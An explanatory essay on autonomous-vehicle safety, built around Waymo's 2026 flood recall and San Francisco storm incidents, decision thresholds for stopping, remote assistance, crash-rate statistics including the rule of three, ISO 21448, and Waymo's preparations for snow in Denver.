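On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. It slowed down but still drove into water too deep to cross. Waymo then recalled 3,791 automated driving systems. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), warns that a car could lose control in such water.

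According to the recall documents quoted in KTRK's *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), a car on higher-speed roads "may slow but not stop" after it detects a flooded lane that may be impassable. The system could therefore detect the hazard, but its response was too weak. A better detector of unfamiliar scenes wouldn't by itself have fixed this, because the software still had to respond to the detection by stopping the car.

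That decision is difficult because cameras and lidar mostly record the water's surface, which can look much the same whether the water is 10 centimetres deep or 60. The car has to act on a probability. Let p be the probability that the water is too deep, H the harm of driving into deep water, and S the harm of stopping for water that is shallow enough to cross. Stopping is better when

p × H > (1 − p) × S, or p > S / (H + S).

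If driving into deep water is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the car should stop whenever p exceeds about 5%. On a fast road, a stationary car is more likely to be hit from behind, and if that makes an unnecessary stop five times as harmful, the threshold rises to 20%. Such a calculation might explain why the problem affected higher-speed roads in particular, but the recall letter gives no cause.

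Waymo's interim remedy reduced the cars' exposure to floods by tightening the weather limits on where and when they could drive and by updating their maps. All the affected vehicles had this update by 20 April, the day of the San Antonio incident. The company also told KTRK that it was restricting access to areas where flash floods might occur and working on further software safeguards. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA wrote on 11 May, and the agency required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

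### Slowing and stopping

Slowing down shortens the distance a car needs to stop, so it helps when the car can't see far. With the response time and braking used earlier, a car that can see 50 metres ahead can stop in time from 40 mph. If it can see 25 metres, the limit is about 24 mph. On packed snow, where a car can brake at only about 2 m/s², the limit is about 26 mph even with 50 metres of visibility. Slowing down helps much less when the road is impassable, as it was in San Antonio.

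Stopping keeps the car from driving into the hazard, but it can create another one. During a storm on 18 November 2026, water spouted from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco and flooded two lanes. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes other cars could still use. A witness who filmed it complained that the car was blocking the shallowest lane and that the hazard was getting worse. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) also reports that several Waymos caused traffic jams.

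The car on Oak Street made the opposite error to the one in San Antonio, if it was an error at all. For a passenger, waiting in front of the water was probably safer than driving through it. That same morning, firefighters in another part of the city rescued two people whose cars got stuck in floodwater, so human drivers also misjudge depth. But much of the burden of stopping fell on the people queued behind the Waymo, and a stopping rule based only on the car's own risk would leave them out. With a lower threshold for stopping, fewer cars enter deep water but more block the road in front of shallow water. To reduce both, the car needs a better estimate of depth or a safer place to stop.

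A blocked lane can also delay an ambulance. In July 2026, the US Department of Transportation urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department's warning that a vehicle that can't interact safely with emergency responders is "a danger to the general public".

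A stationary car on a fast road can be deadly, whatever caused it to stop. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal US crashes in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so these crashes can't be counted as failures of a deliberate fallback.

Pulling over to the kerb is usually safer than stopping in a lane, but the car needs a free space and perception that still works well enough to reach it. Pulling over also leaves the journey unfinished. On the morning of the San Francisco storm, one passenger reported that his Waymo had pulled over more than ten times in an hour and a half as it met flooded streets.

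### Handing over to people

A human driver can often interpret a scene that the software can't and move the car out of the way. This works only if the driver is attentive and knows that help is needed. NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. The operator in the Tempe crash had the same task but wasn't watching the road.

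Drivers' expectations also affect how closely they watch the road. In its letter, the agency lists public statements by Tesla and Elon Musk, including that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether they are accurate. A driver who believes such statements has less reason to watch closely in fog, when a handover is most likely to be needed. Fog and glare can also impair the driver's view, so even a prompt handover may be unsafe.

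A driverless car can ask a remote operator for help. The operator may recognise that a lane is passable or suggest another route, but can't respond quickly enough to prevent a collision seconds away. Remote help is therefore more useful for getting a stopped car moving again than for emergencies.

Human help also tends to run short when conditions are worst. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each car needs help once every five hours, and each request takes three minutes. That makes 200 requests an hour, enough to keep ten people busy. If a storm makes every car ask for help every ten minutes, the fleet makes 6,000 requests an hour and needs 300 people. Staffing for average demand fails because the requests aren't independent, just as the failures of two sensors aren't independent if both struggle in fog.

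The passenger whose car kept pulling over also said he could no longer connect to support, and guessed that too many people were calling. This is weak evidence about Waymo's remote assistance, because the staff who talk to passengers may not be the ones who help the cars. But Barmann compares the day to two earlier days when stopped Waymos made traffic worse, a blackout in December 2025 and the Fourth of July in 2026. Many cars can easily need help at once on days like those.

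### Suspending service

A company can avoid most of these problems by keeping its cars off the road. Waymo paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. on 18 November, roughly 40 minutes after the car stopped on Oak Street. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an online register of incidents, adds that another Waymo was disabled at a second location. Waymo said it had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before the pause, but these measures did not keep its cars from blocking flooded streets.

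Five days later, Waymo stopped service before the next forecast storm, so its cars didn't have to judge the depth of the water or find somewhere to stop. A weather forecast can give hours of warning, while a camera gives seconds. But forecasts cover whole regions and are sometimes wrong, so a company that relies on them will cancel many journeys its cars could have completed safely. Passengers then have to travel some other way, and some may ride with human drivers who also misjudge the water.

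Suspending service also doesn't help with hazards that nobody forecasts, such as a burst water main or a truck that sheds its load. For those, the car still needs its own detector and fallback.

A regulator can restrict service too. Earlier in November, California temporarily barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a series of incidents, ABC News reported. In one, three cars entered an active construction zone, the same type of hazard that led to the company's June recall. In another, a car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were attempting to block the road. Waymo said none of the incidents caused a collision or injury.

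## What test scores and driving records show about safety

Parking a fleet during a storm lowers its risk without making its models any better at driving in storms. The same car can therefore have a low crash rate and a poor score in a snow test. A fleet's risk is a sum over the conditions c that it drives in:

R = Σ_c P(c) · f(c) · u(c) · s(c)

Here, P(c) is the share of miles driven in condition c, and f(c) is the number of dangerous errors per million miles in that condition. The share of those errors that cause harm despite detection and fallback is u(c), and s(c) is the average severity of that harm, where 1 is an average injury crash. The figures below are invented.

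| Condition | Share of miles | Errors per million miles | Share not prevented | Severity | Contribution to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 95% | 10 | 5% | 1 | 0.48 |
| Rain | 4.9% | 40 | 10% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Heavy snow | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% | 2 | 1.00 |

Heavy snow accounts for one mile in 1,000 but 60% of the total risk of about 1.67. If the company parks its cars whenever it snows heavily, the risk falls to 0.67, although the models would be as error-prone in snow as before.

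### What each test measures

Each kind of evidence covers only part of the sum.

| Evidence | What it helps to estimate | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption score | Which models make more perception errors, part of f(c) | The error rate in real weather, and the other three terms |
| Calibration score | Whether a monitor can trust the model's confidence, part of u(c) | Whether an alarm comes in time and the fallback is safe |
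| Closed-loop test | f(c), u(c) and sometimes impact speed, in simulated scenes | How often such scenes occur, and how faithful they are |
| Driving record | The whole sum, for the conditions driven | The separate terms, and any condition the fleet avoids |

A perception score is more informative when it takes braking into account. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) averaged five detectors' confidence that a stop sign was ahead and checked whether the average passed a threshold while the car could still stop comfortably. At 30 mph, with a one-second reaction time, they calculate a stopping distance of 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on slippery wet asphalt. Detectors that first become confident 40 metres from the sign therefore pass on the dry road but fail on the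 wet one. The test covers one sign on a straight road, and the researchers warn that their threshold is not a general safety standard.

A simulator can also estimate a planner's overall crash rate if its traffic is realistic and hazards occur about as often as on real roads. *TeraSim* (2025) describes such a test of the planner in Autoware, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 episodes, the planner crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times the human rate that the paper uses for comparison. The planner received the true positions of all objects, so perception errors caused none of the crashes. A crash rate this high is quick to measure, but a planner as safe as the average human driver would crash only about once in 540,000 simulated miles. At that rate, small flaws in the simulated traffic could affect the estimate more than the planner's own mistakes.

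### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published far more evidence of safe driving than any other driverless fleet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives crash rates per million miles from Waymo's safety data page, which counts crashes regardless of fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
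|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent.

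The human rates come from police reports of passenger-vehicle crashes in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates vary within a county. It also raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

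The comparison does not adjust for time of day. It does not adjust separately for weather either, but relies on both groups driving in the same places. Waymo acknowledges that these cities have no appreciable snowfall, so neither set of figures covers driving in snow.

### Independent checks and criticism

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even minor crashes to NHTSA, but human drivers often don't report theirs to the police. The researchers therefore kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars.

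Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. For injury crashes alone, the reduction was 81%, almost the same as in Waymo's own figures.

Deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report takes judgement, but less so for injury crashes, so the close agreement on those is good support for Waymo's claim. IIHS is more critical of the federal data because companies don't have to report their mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it for its driverless cars. Nobody can therefore calculate comparable crash rates for its competitors, and the institute considers the current system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion.

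Empty cars may also distort injury comparisons, because a crash involving one has fewer people to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, analysed federal crash reports from several companies and found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. In one comparison, someone was injured in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes with human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

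That result concerns how severe a crash is once it has happened, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's lower injury rate comes from empty cars. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the rate of crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by as much as the injury rate. Empty cars also can't account for the large drop in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists.

The human drivers in these comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's insurance claims over 25.3 million miles with those of people driving recent car models. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for injuries. No such comparison exists for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

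This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the average driver on surface streets in these cities. The poor benchmark results described earlier don't contradict it, because the tested models are mostly research systems that lack Waymo's sensors, maps and remote assistance, and many of the tests focus on conditions that its cars rarely or never drive in.

### What the average hides

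Suppose storms make up 0.1% of a fleet's miles, and the crash rate in them is 20 times the usual rate. Relative to the usual rate, the overall rate is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 20 = 1.019.

The storms raise the average by only 1.9%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance. A company could therefore publish an excellent average while its cars were dangerous in storms. For the same reason, parking the cars in storms can't explain much of Waymo's advantage. If human drivers have 20 times as many crashes in those storms, removing the storms from the comparison changes the 82% reduction by less than half a percentage point.

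The average can also hide differences in crash risk between lighting conditions. Jang's paper cites a 2024 study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which compared 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. In most matched conditions, the automated vehicles were less likely to crash than the human-driven ones, but at dawn and dusk they crashed 5.25 times as often. The study pools driverless cars with driver-assistance systems, so this figure may not apply to Waymo.

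Crash rates leave out failures that involve no collision, such as the traffic jams that Campbell reported and the November incursions into freeway construction zones.

A fleet with no recorded crashes can still have a surprisingly high crash rate. If crashes occur independently at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is exp(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. If a fleet drives n miles without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on its crash rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

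Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in three of its cities. The table applies the rule to each, with rates per million miles.

| City | Miles driven (millions) | Upper bound for Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's page lists all three as a 100% reduction, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly. In Los Angeles, Waymo's true rate is very probably less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, it could be higher than the human rate. Human drivers would have had only about two such crashes on average over the same distance, and about 15% of the time they would have had none.

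The bound is much weaker for rare conditions. If 0.1% of Waymo's 271.3 million miles were in storms, that would be about 271,000 miles. Even with no injury crashes in those miles, the upper bound would be 11 per million miles, three times the human average in all weather. Deaths are also too rare for a firm conclusion. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without one to show that it has a lower rate. Waymo doesn't yet report fatal crashes separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

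### New software and new cities

Most of these calculations assume the same driver drove every mile, but a software update can change overnight how the whole fleet drives. Suppose a company installs a new planner after its cars have driven 200 million miles. If the cars then drive 5 million miles without a serious injury, those miles only show that the new planner's serious-injury rate is probably below 0.6 per million miles. That upper limit is nearly three times the human rate in Waymo's data.

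Waymo pools the driving data from all its releases. It argues that splitting the data by release would leave too few miles for reliable results, and that most of the miles are recent. Older miles remain relevant if an update changes little, but if an update made the cars worse, the pooled rate would be slow to show it. Waymo relies on separate tests to approve each release.

Insurers have a similar problem when they set a price for a new city. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, studied 648 Waymo crashes, including minor ones, over about 116 million miles. The rate ranged from 2.9 per million miles in Phoenix to 10.2 in Austin. Insurers commonly combine a city's own rate with the average for all cities:

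estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate

The weight Z grows with the number of miles driven. It was 0.46 for Phoenix and 0.12 for Austin, so Austin's estimate of 6.1 is close to the overall average of 5.6.

Because a new city has no crash record, Jang's main model uses data from similar cities. It forecasts between 0.2 and 3.9 crashes per million miles for Denver, 0.1 and 8.3 for Boston, and 0.05 and 11.3 for Miami. The central forecasts of about one crash or fewer per million miles look too low, since no city with a crash record had a rate below 2.9. Judging by the model's parameters, these forecasts may leave out the effect of Waymo's main software version.

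The width of the ranges is more informative, but Denver's range shows a weakness of the method. It is the narrowest because Denver resembles Austin and Phoenix in its streets, population, land use and past crashes. The measure of similarity doesn't include snow, which is common in Denver and rare in the other two cities.

### Triggering conditions and unknown hazards

Engineers need a way to look for hazards before they cause crashes. ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the vehicle is broken, a field it calls the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A companion standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed circuit.

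A triggering condition is a specific feature of a situation that sets off a hazardous response. For example, a low sun behind a traffic light can saturate the camera, and the car may drive through a red light. The camera is working as designed, but the design isn't good enough for that situation. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as when a driver stops supervising the car.

ISO 21448 divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For known hazards, the developer improves the design or restricts where the car may drive, then tests whether the change worked. The developer searches for unknown hazards through long road tests, varied simulations and incident analysis, and keeps monitoring the cars after release.

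Under the standard, developers don't have to find everything in this search, but they do have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, using a criterion they set and justify themselves. One possible target is a number of test miles without a hazardous event, which the rule of three can convert into an upper bound on the rate of such events. But like the Good-Turing estimate, this bound doesn't cover conditions absent from the data. Developers have to look for those deliberately, using weather records, accident reports and experience from other places.

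### How Waymo argues that it is ready for snow

Waymo has described how it prepares for a condition outside its earlier operating limits. The four steps in Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) are the company's own account:

1. **Study the condition.** Waymo distinguishes light snow, whiteouts, slush, ice and snow piled beside the road. By October 2025, it had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada.
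2. **Adapt the system.** Heaters and cleaning equipment keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from bare road, and changes speed and braking when the tyres have less grip.
3. **Test it.** Waymo combines public roads with simulation and closed tracks, where cars can lose traction on ice without endangering anyone.
4. **Expand gradually.** The company sets rules for when its cars may operate, based on local conditions.

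In terms of the risk formula, the second step should reduce errors, the third should measure them, and the fourth limits how many miles the cars drive in dangerous snow. The plan also covers loss of grip, which corruption benchmarks omit. But it includes no error rates or passing threshold, so outsiders can't check whether the cars are ready.

The snow miles alone could not establish this. After 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper bound on the injury-crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's current cities. Lowering the bound to that human rate would take about 800,000 miles without an injury crash. Human drivers probably crash more often per mile in snow, so a fair comparison might need fewer miles, but Waymo's argument still depends heavily on its simulations and track tests.

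Weather interfered with Waymo's testing plan in Denver. The company began testing there in September 2025, and the city then had its hottest, driest winter in nearly a century, Metzger reported in the local newspaper Westword. Waymo told the television station Denver7 that the entire fleet benefits from what one vehicle learns, including lessons from snowstorms in Minneapolis, where Waymo (2025) had announced the start of driving that November.

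This is plausible for falling snow and slippery roads, which are much alike in both cities. It is less certain for how each city clears its streets and how people drive on them. In the sidewalk-robot experiments described earlier, adding data from the test sites nearly doubled the distance the robots covered before failing.

Waymo introduced its Denver service in stages. Some test cars had an employee in the driver's seat and others had nobody inside, and by August 2026 the company had been carrying its own staff for more than a month (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). Public rides began in September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Denver's first winter with public service is therefore a test of whether experience with snow elsewhere carries over. Detroit is at an earlier stage, and driverless testing began there in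 October (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*).

Waymo's move onto freeways shows that a staged expansion can still go wrong. Before California banned Waymo from freeways in November, its cars had again entered construction zones, despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents in May (KQED, *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). The ban will remain until Waymo shows the state that it has fixed the problem. Waymo has also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluates its performance (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).
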